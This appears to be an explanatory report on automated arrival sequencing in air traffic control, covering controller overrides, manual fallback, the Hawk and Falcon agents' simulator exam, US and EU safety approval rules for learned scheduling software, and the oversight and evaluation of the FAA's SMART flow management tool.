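Controllers are freer to refuse an automated decision when refusing takes little effort. At Phoenix, a controller remarked that a jet seemed to fit better on the other runway, "but I'll take him". The aircraft was already on its way, so accepting it was less trouble than arguing. Management can make refusal harder still. If supervisors must explain every override but never an acceptance, they will learn to accept. A provider could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of overrides and acceptances.

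A controller who can't sequence aircraft without the tool can't realistically reject its sequence. According to Procter and Rouncefield, UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. They warn that controllers who only supervise software may lose their skills, and suggest rotating roles and keeping up hands-on work. But those hours give no practice in manual sequencing if an arrival manager is running, so a provider that relies on manual work as a fallback would have to schedule some.

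### Going back to manual sequencing

If the arrival manager fails, controllers still have radar and radio. They can space aircraft by distance, as Phoenix's terminal controllers did before the NASA tools, while a coordinator works out the landing order by talking to the controllers. The last frozen order is a good place to start if it is still visible after the failure.

In the NASA simulation, when the coordinator suspended a small aircraft, its controller lost the position marker, timeline entry and speed advice for that flight. At one point that controller had six aircraft, most of them flying detours until a gap appeared, and reported a higher workload. In a full outage, every controller would lose those aids for every flight at once.

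Controllers will probably need larger buffers when they space aircraft manually. If they need 30 seconds without the tool, rather than the 15 seconds in the earlier table, they can land 36 mid-sized jets an hour instead of 43. If 43 an hour keep arriving, seven will be left over after an hour, and the next one to join the queue will wait nearly 12 minutes. Flow managers therefore have to reduce arrivals soon after the failure, though many of the aircraft due in the next hour will already be in the air.

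Restarting the software is also risky, because the landing order it calculates from its predictions might contradict the one controllers had built by hand. A supervisor should enter the controllers' order before anyone else sees the new timeline.

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* used a 24-minute simulator exercise with cruising traffic, in which controllers had eight minutes of high automation, eight with ordinary tools, and eight with high automation that malfunctioned. They handled more than 15 aircraft on average and had up to three conflicts to solve at once. An exercise like this can test how controllers handle the switch between levels of automation, but not how using the tool every day for five years affects them.

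### How far automation has gone

NASA's Newark simulation, described earlier, had no controller, but it used perfect predictions and did not check in detail that the aircraft stayed far enough apart.

Project Bluebird, a British partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing agents that control cruising traffic. The agents give each aircraft headings and heights, which is the kind of work needed to carry out a landing order, but they don't choose the order. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on the final exam exercises of NATS's five-month basic course for trainee controllers. One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while the other, Falcon, searches for efficient paths for all the aircraft together.

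Each agent controlled three half-hour simulations in a fictional sector while an instructor watched and graded it. A separate assessor then gave the overall result:

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
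| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A candidate must be satisfactory in everything to pass, so both agents failed. In their comments on safety, the assessors recorded no case of aircraft getting too close, so a scoring system that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents full marks. But trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if nobody says anything further, for example by stopping a climb 1,000 feet below a crossing aircraft until it has passed. In their comments on Hawk, the assessors listed six failures to ensure separation in this way and one unsafe instruction.

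The exam was easier than the human one in some respects. The agents sent instructions through a data link, so their radio work wasn't tested, and the assessors didn't grade attitude or resilience. The grading seems reasonably reliable. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their rankings agreed moderately well (an average correlation of 0.59), and they were as consistent in scoring agents as in scoring trainees.

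In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic providers' trade association CANSO, NATS researcher Richard Cannon blames one agent's failure on processing power. The team had limited how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. That could explain poor planning, but not Hawk's second unsatisfactory safety grade, which came after the team had revised its rules.

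Karp and Iannotta described plans in *Aerospace America* for a "shadow" trial in 2026. An agent would receive live data from the London control centre but send its instructions only to simulated copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its decisions with the controllers'. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) describes the project as research into modelling and decision support and mentions no live trial. In November 2026, Procter and colleagues reported on controllers watching the agents Hawk and Falcon, which were still working in a simulated sector.

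## Safety approval before a sequencing model is used

Before an agent like Hawk or Falcon, or an ordinary sequencing model, can influence real traffic, the air traffic provider has to produce a safety case. This is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ICAO requires providers to manage safety systematically, so the steps are similar in most countries. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) sets out the US version for the Air Traffic Organization, the part of the FAA that runs air traffic control:

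1. Describe the change, including the people and systems it affects.
2. List the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to harm.
3. Rate how severe each effect of a hazard could be, and then how likely that effect is.
4. Combine the two ratings into a low, medium or high risk. A change with a high risk cannot go ahead.
5. Set safety requirements that reduce the risk, and predict how much will remain.
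6. Have the responsible managers sign.
7. Monitor the system in use to check the prediction.

The assessment of a small change can stop after the first step or two if nobody finds a hazard. New functions in a decision support tool, such as an arrival manager, usually need the full process, in which a panel of controllers, engineers and other specialists agrees on the ratings.

| Severity | What happens |
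|---|---|
| Minimal | Little or no effect on the service |
| Minor | Someone has to act, but has ample time |
| Major | An accident is possible unless someone responds promptly, but it never becomes imminent |
| Hazardous | Aircraft narrowly avoid an accident, or have one that kills nobody |
| Catastrophic | At least one person dies |

Likelihood also has five grades. An effect is "frequent" if it happens at least once in 1,000 operations, "probable" down to once in 100,000, "remote" down to once in 10 million and "extremely remote" down to once in a billion. Anything rarer is "extremely improbable".

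### Three hazards of a sequencing model

Suppose a provider wants to introduce a sequencing model at an airport with 400 arrivals a day. The rates and ratings in this example are made up.

The first hazard is a landing order that the aircraft cannot fly. In the earlier four-aircraft example, the order L1 L2 H1 H2 was impossible if L2 had to overtake a heavy jet on the same route. The controller has to reject such an order and work out another while keeping all the other aircraft apart. There is usually plenty of time to do this, so the effect is minor. When time is short, the extra work could make the controller notice late that two other aircraft are getting close, which is a major effect.

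If simulations produce one unflyable order in every 500 arrivals, the minor effect is frequent. If one in 1,000 of those orders leads to a late reaction, the major effect is remote, happening once in 500,000 arrivals, or about once every three and a half years at this airport. The panel has to rate both effects, because the minor one may carry the higher risk.

The FAA manual ranks removing a hazard by design first, followed by automatic safeguards, warnings, and then procedures and training. Training alone is normally not enough. In a sequencing model, the designer can make "no overtaking on the same route" a hard constraint, which is much stronger than telling controllers to watch for impossible landing sequences.

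The second hazard is a wrong aircraft category. If the flight plan lists a heavy jet as a large one, the model may schedule the next large jet 69 seconds behind it instead of 138. The controller is still responsible for wake separation and would normally widen the gap. But if the radar label takes the aircraft type from the same flight plan, the controller sees the same error. A wrong flight plan is dangerous even without the model, but the model makes it worse by planning the short gap well in advance, so that it looks normal.

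Engineers call this a common cause failure, because one fault defeats several defences at once. The FAA manual treats a catastrophic hazard as high risk if a common cause failure could produce it, even when the effect is extremely improbable. The provider would have to fix this before introducing the tool. One way is to compare the category in the flight plan with the one the aircraft broadcasts, and use the larger gap when they disagree. The opposite mistake, listing a large jet as heavy, is safe but wastes 69 seconds of runway time.

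The third hazard is losing the tool without warning. The manual's closest example is a failure of the automatic coordination between control facilities, which it rates minimal in light or normal traffic and minor in heavy traffic. An arrival manager might get the same ratings at an airport that could cope without it. Those ratings would be too low at an airport that had raised its landing rate because of the tool, since controllers working by hand could not keep up with the arrivals.

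A spare computer helps if the first one breaks down, but not if the software has a bug, because both computers run the same program. The safety requirements therefore have to include the return to manual sequencing described earlier.

### Gathering evidence

The panel's ratings are predictions, and the FAA wants objective evidence for them where possible, such as test results, simulations or records of similar systems. The manual warns against assuming that something will not happen because it has not happened yet.

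Trials alone cannot practically show that an event is rare. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in 100,000 arrivals, a provider would need to see about 300,000 arrivals without it. At 400 arrivals a day, that takes more than two years. A provider can test more traffic in simulation, but the results are useful only if the simulation reproduces the conditions that cause the failure. The provider can also insert faults, for instance by giving the model 100 wrong aircraft categories and counting how many the cross-check catches.

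Another option is to run the model beside the live system without letting it affect traffic. According to FAA guidance from October 2022 on buying new systems, even this needs a safety analysis first, especially if controllers are asked for feedback on the tool while they work.

The approval includes a monitoring plan. The manual advises against using the worst accident as the measure, because a provider could wait decades for one. For the three hazards above, the provider could track unflyable orders per 1,000 arrivals, disagreements about aircraft category, and the minutes controllers need to restore a steady flow after an outage. If the results are worse than predicted, the manager who accepted the risk must either accept the higher risk and sign again or reconvene the panel.

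### When an advisory tool deserves lighter demands

An advisory tool usually faces lighter requirements, because its errors cause harm only if a person misses them. Suppose a wrong category reaches the schedule once in 10,000 arrivals. If controllers catch 99 out of 100 of these errors, one in a million arrivals gets too short a gap, which counts as remote. If they catch only nine out of ten, the rate is one in 100,000, which counts as probable. They may catch none if their radar labels show the same wrong category.

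The lighter treatment is therefore justified only if the person's check is independent and realistic. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union's aviation safety agency applies a similar test to the AI tools that approved organisations use (EASA, 2026). A tool may not need qualification (formal proof that it is fit for its task) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

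Controllers can independently check only part of what an arrival sequencing system produces. They check the distance between aircraft with radar and their own rules, but they have no similar check on whether the landing order is a good one. Automation bias makes even the checks they can do less reliable. Calling the whole product "advisory" would apply the lighter approval standard to both the spacing and the order.

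The label can also become outdated even if the software doesn't change. A provider may cut staff because the tool saves work, raise the landing rate, or start sending the tool's speed advice straight to pilots. Each of these changes weakens the controller's check or makes the consequences of an error worse, so the provider should redo the analysis.

### Who signs in the United States

The panel records its work in a safety risk management document, which lists the hazards, ratings, requirements and monitoring plan. For each safety requirement, a manager with the power to fund it signs to commit to carrying it out. Another manager signs to approve the document. A senior official of the affected organisation signs to accept the remaining risk and becomes accountable for the monitoring.

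If a hazard was high risk before any safety requirements were applied, the FAA's Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service must also approve the provider's plan to reduce that risk. This office is independent of the Air Traffic Organization, but both belong to the FAA, which both runs and regulates air traffic control.

A major new system also goes through the FAA's acquisition process. It first runs at one "key site", where staff test it closely. The in-service decision then authorises wider deployment. Before that decision, a director in the FAA's safety organisation must approve the programme office's safety report. Every safety item on a review checklist must also be closed or have a plan for closing it that the director has approved.

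The 2022 guidance says that no single FAA organisation can approve a project alone:

| Who approves | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Programme office | Whether the developer has met the contract |
| Joint Resources Council | Whether to fund the project |
| Official accepting the risk | Whether the system performs safely enough |
| Safety organisation | Whether it meets all the safety requirements |

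Any of the four can stop deployment, so a developer can fulfill the contract and still not get the system into use.

The guidance also calls for more care in writing software when a failure could do more damage. Developers can use DO-278A, an industry standard for air traffic software with stricter requirements for more dangerous functions. If the panel underrates a hazard at the start, the software may therefore get less testing.

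### The extra US rules for AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, issued Memorandum M-25-21, which adds requirements for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. AI that performs safety-critical functions of traffic control systems is presumed to be high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing for a particular system, but it must publish a summary of its reasons.

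For high-impact AI, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment
- write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews
- have the person accepting the risk sign the assessment
- train the people who use the system, and provide suitable human oversight
- monitor the system and collect feedback from users.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they meet these requirements, and they must safely stop using AI that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for one system if meeting it would increase risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work. Small, temporary pilot projects are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

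Many sequencing models probably fall outside these rules, because the memorandum does not count a system as AI if its behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules". That describes NASA's first-come, first-served scheduler, and arguably also Balakrishnan and Chandran's dynamic programme. A learned scheduler such as Maru's would count as AI, and so would a conventional scheduler that gets its arrival times from a learned predictor. Two models could therefore produce the same landing order, but only one would need an AI impact assessment.

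Sequencing software can still be high-impact if a controller approves the landing order, because the memorandum says that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. If a supervisor only has time to veto the order, the software's proposal seems to be the principal basis for the decision.

The chief data and AI officer of the U.S. Department of Transportation approves the department's high-impact AI uses, except those of the FAA. Order 1351.41 (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) delegates approval of FAA uses in line with the FAA's own legal powers, but does not specify which FAA official decides. The published order is dated 26 August 2026, but its effective date is given as "JULY XX, 2026".

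### The European Union's rules

In Europe, the provider's main obligations come from Regulation 2017/373, which applies to both conventional and learned software. The provider must tell its supervising authority, usually a national one, about a planned change to its systems. It must then show that its safety criteria are valid and that the change meets them and will continue to do so.

The authority must review a change when the safety argument is likely to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider and the possible consequences are serious enough. A provider's first learned scheduler would probably need review. If the authority reviews a change, the provider cannot put it into service without approval. Otherwise, the provider can go ahead based on its own assessment.

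Delegated Regulation 2023/1768 deals with the equipment itself, and creates three routes:

| Equipment | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Supports the separation of aircraft, or communication between controllers and pilots | EASA issues a certificate |
| Sends or receives the signals and data used for navigation and surveillance | An approved design organisation declares that it complies |
| Other air traffic equipment | The provider that installs it, or an approved design organisation, states that it complies |

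An arrival manager that only calculates times could belong in the third group. If the manufacturer builds it into the system that controllers use to keep aircraft apart, it may need EASA certification with the rest of that system. A certificate covers the equipment, so the provider still has to assess how the tool will work at its own airport.

Neither regulation was written with machine learning in mind, and EASA is developing additional rules for it. Its AI roadmap distinguishes four levels:

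| Level | What the AI does | Possible example in arrival sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information, with no direct link to a decision | Analysing past delays |
| 1 | Assists a person | Proposing an order that a supervisor accepts or rejects |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions under human oversight | Sending speed instructions while a controller watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Running the whole arrival flow |

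The examples do not come from EASA. Under this scheme, the same learned scheduler could move from level 1 to level 2 if the provider connected it to a data link.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly leaves aviation to aviation law. Its list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the EU must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, when it writes aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component. These requirements will therefore apply to a sequencing model through aviation rules.

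EASA began that work on 10 November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing draft specifications for trustworthy AI that are general enough to cover several areas of aviation. According to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal was due in 2026 to bring the specifications into the rules for each area. An EASA list of rules to be amended, apparently for this project, includes both regulations described above and the one on controller licences.

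In September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. It had published a new draft of its AI guidance in June, but did not mention the second proposal in its account of recent work. At the end of 2026, a European provider that wants to use a learned sequencing model must therefore follow binding rules on changes and equipment, but the specifications for the machine learning are apparently still drafts.

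The United Kingdom kept Regulation 2017/373 in its own law when it left the EU. A UK provider assesses its own changes, and the Civil Aviation Authority decides which ones to review. The EU's equipment regulation and AI Act came later and do not apply in the UK. It is unclear whether the authority has any binding requirements specifically for air traffic software that uses machine learning.

### What is hard about learned components

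With conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. EASA points out that this is difficult with a learned model, because its behaviour depends on its training data.

One difficulty is covering all the conditions in the training data. An airport with four runway layouts, five bands of wind, three of visibility and six typical mixes of traffic has 360 possible combinations. Spread evenly, the 8,760 hours in a year would give each combination about 24 hours, but real weather is uneven. The data may contain hundreds of hours of calm summer mornings and none of a snowstorm on the least-used runway. Even a very large dataset can have such gaps, so the provider has to count hours by condition rather than in total.

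A learned model can also behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in its training data. For example, a scheduler trained on Valencia's ordinary traffic would have had few relevant examples to draw on during the 2012 diversions there. Code that checks separation, as in Maru's system, would still block an unsafe gap, but it would not ensure a sensible landing order. The provider can have the software switch to first-come, first-served order when it detects unfamiliar traffic, but someone then has to prove that the detection is reliable.

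Updates to a sequencing model are also hard to approve. When an engineer corrects one line in a conventional scheduler, the provider can often show which functions the correction affects. Retraining a model can change its response to any situation, including ones it previously handled well, so the provider has to repeat most of its tests. This makes frequent updates expensive, but without them the model's training data slowly becomes less representative as new routes and aircraft types are introduced.

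According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Read strictly, this position would rule out many neural networks, even if separate code checked their output.

EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and the US-based SAE International have been preparing a joint standard for developing and approving machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It was still a draft in 2025, and it is unclear whether they have published it since. EASA's September 2026 overview does not mention it. The drafts focused on models that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in use. Maru's scheduler learned by trial and error, so the first edition would probably not cover it.

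### A wrong objective, met perfectly

Other difficulties, such as a mistyped weight, affect every optimiser, learned or not. In the earlier example with two aircraft, a weight of 70 on aircraft delay put A first. If someone types 700 by mistake, B goes first, but every gap is still legal, the calculation is correct, and a test that compares the result with the specification will pass.

FAA guidance distinguishes verification, which checks that developers built the product to its specification, from validation, which checks that it is the right product for the job. Even if verification can show that a dynamic programme finds the landing order with the lowest score, validation is still needed to show whether that order is desirable. To validate a model, a provider could replay a month of past traffic through it, identify the most delayed flights, and ask controllers and airlines whether the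 reasons for those delays make sense.

A mathematically exact method is easier to verify than a neural network, but it needs no less scrutiny overall, because it will optimise a badly chosen objective as thoroughly as a good one. A learned scheduler can be both hard to verify and built around a bad objective, because its designers also have to choose the score it is trained to maximise.

### Does anyone examine the weights?

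The US safety process is not designed to judge whether a sequencing model treats airlines fairly. Under the FAA manual, staff should not use the process to account for financial, budgetary or environmental considerations unrelated to safety. If a model always put one airline's small jets last, the safety panel would ask whether the wait made them run low on fuel or overloaded a controller. If neither happened, the unequal treatment would not be a safety hazard.

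The FAA's acquisition process considers costs and benefits, and a review 6 to 24 months after a system enters service assesses whether it meets customers' needs. That review could reveal complaints from airlines. But a system can deliver its promised total saving while one airline bears most of the delay.

The OMB memorandum goes further in its wording, since it includes fairness among the risks of AI. Its protections are mainly for individuals, such as human review for people affected by a decision and safeguards against unlawful discrimination. An airline whose flights keep losing places in the landing order might use the feedback channel. But the memorandum may not apply if the model is an ordinary optimiser, even though the weights raise the same question of fairness.

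In Europe, Regulation 2017/373 requires providers to consult the users of their services and forbids them to discriminate between users in ways that breach EU law. An airline could cite the regulation if it suspected bias in the landing order. EASA also lists fairness and non-discrimination as part of trustworthy AI, under the heading of ethics. Neither text defines a fair landing order or requires a provider to publish its weights or have a regulator approve them.

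Later changes to the weights could receive even less attention. Under the FAA manual, a change that cannot affect the safety of air traffic services needs no safety analysis or record. A new weight might count as a local adaptation of the software, which normally needs the full process. Even then, the panel would study workload and separation, and could approve the change without considering which airline's passengers would wait longer.

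## Oversight in use and the FAA's SMART tool

Once a system is running, its provider has to check whether the predictions in the safety case were right. Because the provider also chose the system and may have praised it in public, an outside overseer needs to be able to check as well. This requires a record of what the software advised and what people did with the advice, measures of success set before the results come in, and a fair comparison with what would have happened without the software. Staff need a safe way to report problems, an independent auditor needs access to the records, and somebody needs the power to switch the system off.

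It is unclear how well arrival managers in use today meet most of these conditions. More is publicly known about SMART, the FAA's new flow management tool, because members of Congress have asked about it since its launch in September 2026. The same oversight conditions apply to SMART, although it does a different job from a sequencing model.

### What SMART does

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The FAA announced the contract with its supplier, a startup called Air Space Intelligence, in June in *MODERN SKIES* (2026). SMART is part of a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, which will become the core technical system of the FAA's national command center. The 12-year contract is worth $875 million. News reports often give that sum as the price of SMART, but the announcement covers both systems, and it is unclear how the money is divided.

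The software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic levels and controller staffing. It predicts where there will be more flights than the airspace or an airport can handle. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describes what happens next:

1. FAA specialists at the SMART center in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia.
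2. The command center passes them to the facilities that control the affected airspace.
3. Local managers decide whether to act on them.

SMART could help during thunderstorms, for example. According to an FAA fact sheet cited in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), the agency currently closes stormy airspace in large rectangles, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. SMART is meant to show planners where those gaps will be.

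A gap is useful only if it is still open when the aircraft gets there. A jet flying at 450 knots that will reach the storm in 90 minutes is 675 nautical miles away. If the gap closes before the jet arrives, a controller has to turn it away at short notice, in airspace where other flights are avoiding the same storm. A bad forecast can therefore add to a controller's work even though SMART never instructs aircraft.

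SMART recommends routes and departure times but does not set the landing order. In its June announcement, the FAA says that SMART helps the agency and airlines agree on "departure and arrival times", but these are planned times, which they can settle before the aircraft takes off. The arrival manager and the controllers still put the aircraft in order as they near the airport.

SMART can affect the landing order indirectly. Suppose two flights are due at the same runway at 11:00 and 11:05, and managers accept a recommended route that saves the second one ten minutes. That flight is now due at 10:55, so first-come, first-served order puts it ahead, although nobody compared the two flights or chose to switch them.

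### What is public about its models and criteria

The FAA's undated fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the tool a "planning layer" that works alongside the agency's existing systems. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The fact sheet lists the main inputs as airline schedules, weather, airport capacity, airspace conditions and operational constraints. It does not name the AI models or give their error rates.

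The missing details matter to the dispute over safety. Democrats on the House transportation committee worry that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually means that a language model has made something up, such as a runway closure. A conventional forecasting model wouldn't do that, but it could predict 30 arrivals in an hour when 45 turn up. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI", which suggests a conventional model but doesn't confirm it. These errors need different tests, so an overseer would first have to know which models SMART uses.

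One accuracy figure is public, and it describes prototypes. Before the FAA chose a supplier, it asked three companies to build digital twins, which are computer models of the national airspace. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that all three represented how the airspace works "at about a 96% confidence level", according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA Administrator*. The quotation doesn't define the 96%. Even if it means that the models predict 96% of flights correctly, most of the errors might fall on stormy days, when planners need the tool most.

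SMART's criteria are just as unclear. The FAA says that the tool helps people agree on the "most efficient" routes and departure times, but a route can be efficient in minutes, in fuel or in the number of flights that get through. If two airlines both want the only gap in a line of storms, a person or a system has to choose between them, and the FAA does not explain in its fact sheet how SMART ranks such flights. The FAA mentions missed connections there as a result of today's planning, but does not list passenger connections among SMART's inputs.

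This question of fairness could become more important. In the June announcement, the FAA says the two systems will let it find and reduce delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance". Bedford has complained that airspace users "essentially schedule however they want". Advice about next month's timetable affects an airline's business more than a ten-minute detour does, and an airline asked to move a flight will want to know why its rival wasn't asked to do the same.

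### From Washington to the whole country in 50 days

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 22 | The FAA announces the contract |
| September 21 | SMART starts in a limited mode around Washington |
| October 9 | House members ask the FAA to pause it |
| October 13 | Committee Democrats request an audit |
| November 10 | The FAA extends SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centers |
| November 13 | A telecommunications failure stops departures nationwide |
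| November 24 | House Democrats ask for proof that the FAA validated SMART |
| November 30 | Their deadline for an answer |

Airlines had doubts before the launch. The October 9 letter published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) cites a September 18 Politico article about airlines' "panic" over the tool, and attributes to airline industry officials the view that it was not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations". The chief executives of United, Delta, American and Southwest nevertheless publicly praised SMART in the FAA's launch announcement, according to *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool* (Belmore, 2026). An airline could want the tool but think the FAA was introducing it too fast. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that regulates it.

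According to the lawmakers' October letter, the Washington launch on September 21 began a 90-day evaluation, to be followed by wider deployment. The FAA expanded SMART nationwide on November 10, after 50 days. That was also faster than the FAA's own plan at launch, which Belmore describes as a gradual extension over the next several months.

The early expansion made the evaluation harder in two ways. While SMART covered only the Washington area, researchers could compare that area with similar ones that didn't have it, but now the whole country does. The first 50 days also ran from late September to early November, so they missed the summer thunderstorm season and winter snow. The full 90 days would have added the Thanksgiving rush and perhaps some snow, but no summer thunderstorms.

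An overseer also needs to know what result would have counted as a failure. Providers can measure many things, and some will look good by luck. If a useless tool has a 5% chance of looking successful on any one measure, it has a 64% chance of looking successful on at least one of 20 independent measures. Choosing the measures in advance prevents the provider from reporting only those that happened to turn out well.

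The lawmakers asked who would judge whether the 90 days had been a success, and by which metrics. It is unclear whether the FAA had settled either question before the launch. At the start, the agency promised fewer delays and cancellations, less stress on controllers and, eventually, lower fares. The results it announced in November were the number of rerouted flights and the time and fuel they saved. These measures may be useful, but they don't show whether cancellations fell or controllers were under less stress.

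### The 180 rerouted flights

The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The total saving was 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons (44 tonnes). SMART helped reroute fewer than four flights a day, around three airports that together handle well over a thousand. That is reasonable for a cautious trial, but it provides little evidence to support a national expansion.

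The announced figures leave out what the rerouted flights were compared with. In a made-up example, a flight normally takes 120 minutes, but a storm is blocking its route. Planners first give it a 150-minute detour, and then SMART finds one that takes 140. That saves 10 minutes compared with the first detour, but only 3 compared with the 143-minute detour a traffic manager would have found without SMART.

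| SMART's route compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| The detour first planned | 10 minutes saved |
| The detour a manager would have found anyway | 3 minutes saved |
| The normal route in good weather | 20 minutes lost |

Only the second row measures what the software added. The first is the easiest to calculate, because both routes are already on file.

The time saved in the FAA's best example was probably calculated in the first way. The FAA said that SMART's recommendations cut 42 minutes from a flight from Tampa to Dallas. The distance is about 800 nautical miles, which takes less than two hours at 450 knots, so the original plan must have included a long detour or a long wait. The route also doesn't pass near Washington, so it is unclear whether this flight is one of the 180.

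The time and fuel figures are also hard to reconcile. Eighty gallons is about 240 kg, but a narrow-body jet burning 50 kg a minute would save 500 kg by flying for ten minutes less. Many of the 180 flights may have been on small regional jets, which burn less, or part of the ten minutes may have been time on the ground, where a jet burns far less fuel than in the air. The averages aren't enough to tell which, and the answer affects any estimate of what SMART could save across the country.

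Effects on other flights are also missing. Suppose a reroute saves one flight ten minutes but sends it through a nearly full block of airspace, where managers then have to delay 12 other flights by a minute each. Total delay across the network rises by two minutes. Delay spread this way in the European simulations described earlier. To rule this out, the FAA would have to publish the delay to flights it did not reroute.

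The result also excludes rejected recommendations. Managers presumably accept the ones that look best, so the average saving among accepted reroutes is probably higher than the average for all the software's proposals. Passengers benefit when managers filter out weak advice, but this means the 10-minute figure reflects both the software and the managers' judgment. A busier office with less time to review proposals might get a lower figure.

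### A fairer comparison

Switching SMART on and off on alternate days and comparing average delays would be a simple test, but it would not have detected an effect at the scale of the Washington trial. A saving of 1,800 minutes over 50 days is 36 minutes a day, or about two seconds per flight if the area has 1,000 flights a day. Weather can change the average delay by many minutes from one day to the next.

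Testing individual recommendations would work better. Once specialists approve a reroute, a computer could decide at random whether to send it on. Flights whose recommendations it held back would get the same planning as all flights before September. With 180 flights in each group, and delays that typically vary by 20 minutes from flight to flight, the difference between the group averages would have a standard error of about two minutes, so a true saving of ten minutes would be easy to detect.

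The random test would miss delays that reroutes cause for other flights, so the FAA would also have to simulate the surrounding traffic with and without each reroute. For an arrival manager, testing on alternate days is more practical, because the landing order affects every aircraft in the queue. An airport could use first-come, first-served order one day and the new model the next, then compare days with similar wind and traffic. Supervisors would need to know which rule was in use, and the trial would need its own safety assessment.

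No foreign system can supply the missing evidence. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager who now teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told Ortutay and Funk that no other country has a working AI tool like SMART. EUROCONTROL is testing one.

### Records of advice and refusals

SMART's recommendations pass through three groups of people, any of which can drop them. An overseer needs a record from each stage, because a log kept only by local managers could make the software look far more reliable than it is. Suppose the 180 reroutes came from 240 recommendations that reached local managers, an acceptance rate of 75%. If the software had originally proposed 600 changes, and the specialists and the command center had dropped 360 of them, only 30% of its advice would have been used.

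Each entry should include the forecast behind the recommendation, the saving it predicted, who accepted or refused it and why, and what happened to the flight. It should also include the software's version number, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an update made the advice better or worse.

In the October letter, lawmakers asked whether the FAA records acceptances and overrides in its National Traffic Management Log or a similar system. They also asked whether a controller can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it. The process is weak at this point because, although the local manager may be able to refuse freely, a reroute reaches the controller as an instruction from the facility's own management, and the controller may not know that software suggested it.

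It is unclear what the FAA logs. The agency says that its staff review every recommendation and that local leadership can decline any of them. A refusal rate would give some initial evidence of whether this review is more than a formality. Like supervisors' acceptance rates, however, it could not show whether managers had refused the right recommendations.

### Reporting problems, and the ground stop

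A fault in a planning tool may go unnoticed if it doesn't cause an accident. An outdated weather feed could send 20 flights towards a gap in the storms after it had closed, and controllers might turn them all away safely. If anyone wrote an incident report, it would describe a busy half-hour in bad weather. Investigators could link the incident to SMART only if the report listed which flights had been following the tool's recommendations.

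Reporting also depends on staff feeling safe to raise problems. House Democrats have cited reports that the agency punished staff who objected on safety grounds to how quickly SMART was being introduced, according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. These allegations are unproven, but if they are true, the absence of reported problems would be poor evidence that SMART is working well.

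The November 13 ground stop was a much more visible failure. It lasted nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. People asked whether SMART had caused it, because it came three days after the national expansion.

*Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA attributed the stop to a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Air Space Intelligence said that SMART, the company's other products and its integration with the FAA did not cause the stop. The FAA's argument is good, because software that sends advice through a chain of people has no obvious way to bring down a communications network, and two events in the same week can easily be a coincidence.

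The denials came quickly, though, and from people with a stake in the answer. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on the day of the failure that there was no indication of a link, and transportation officials repeated this the next day. A published investigation of the telecommunications failure would be stronger evidence. The FAA's reason, that the tool has no direct connection to air traffic control, also applies only to technical faults. The tool can still cause trouble if people accept bad advice from it.

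In their November letter, lawmakers asked what would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART failed. For now, planners could probably return to the tools they used in September. That will become harder as the command center moves to the new backbone system that contains SMART. A single fault might then cut off both SMART's recommendations and the traffic data planners would need to work without them.

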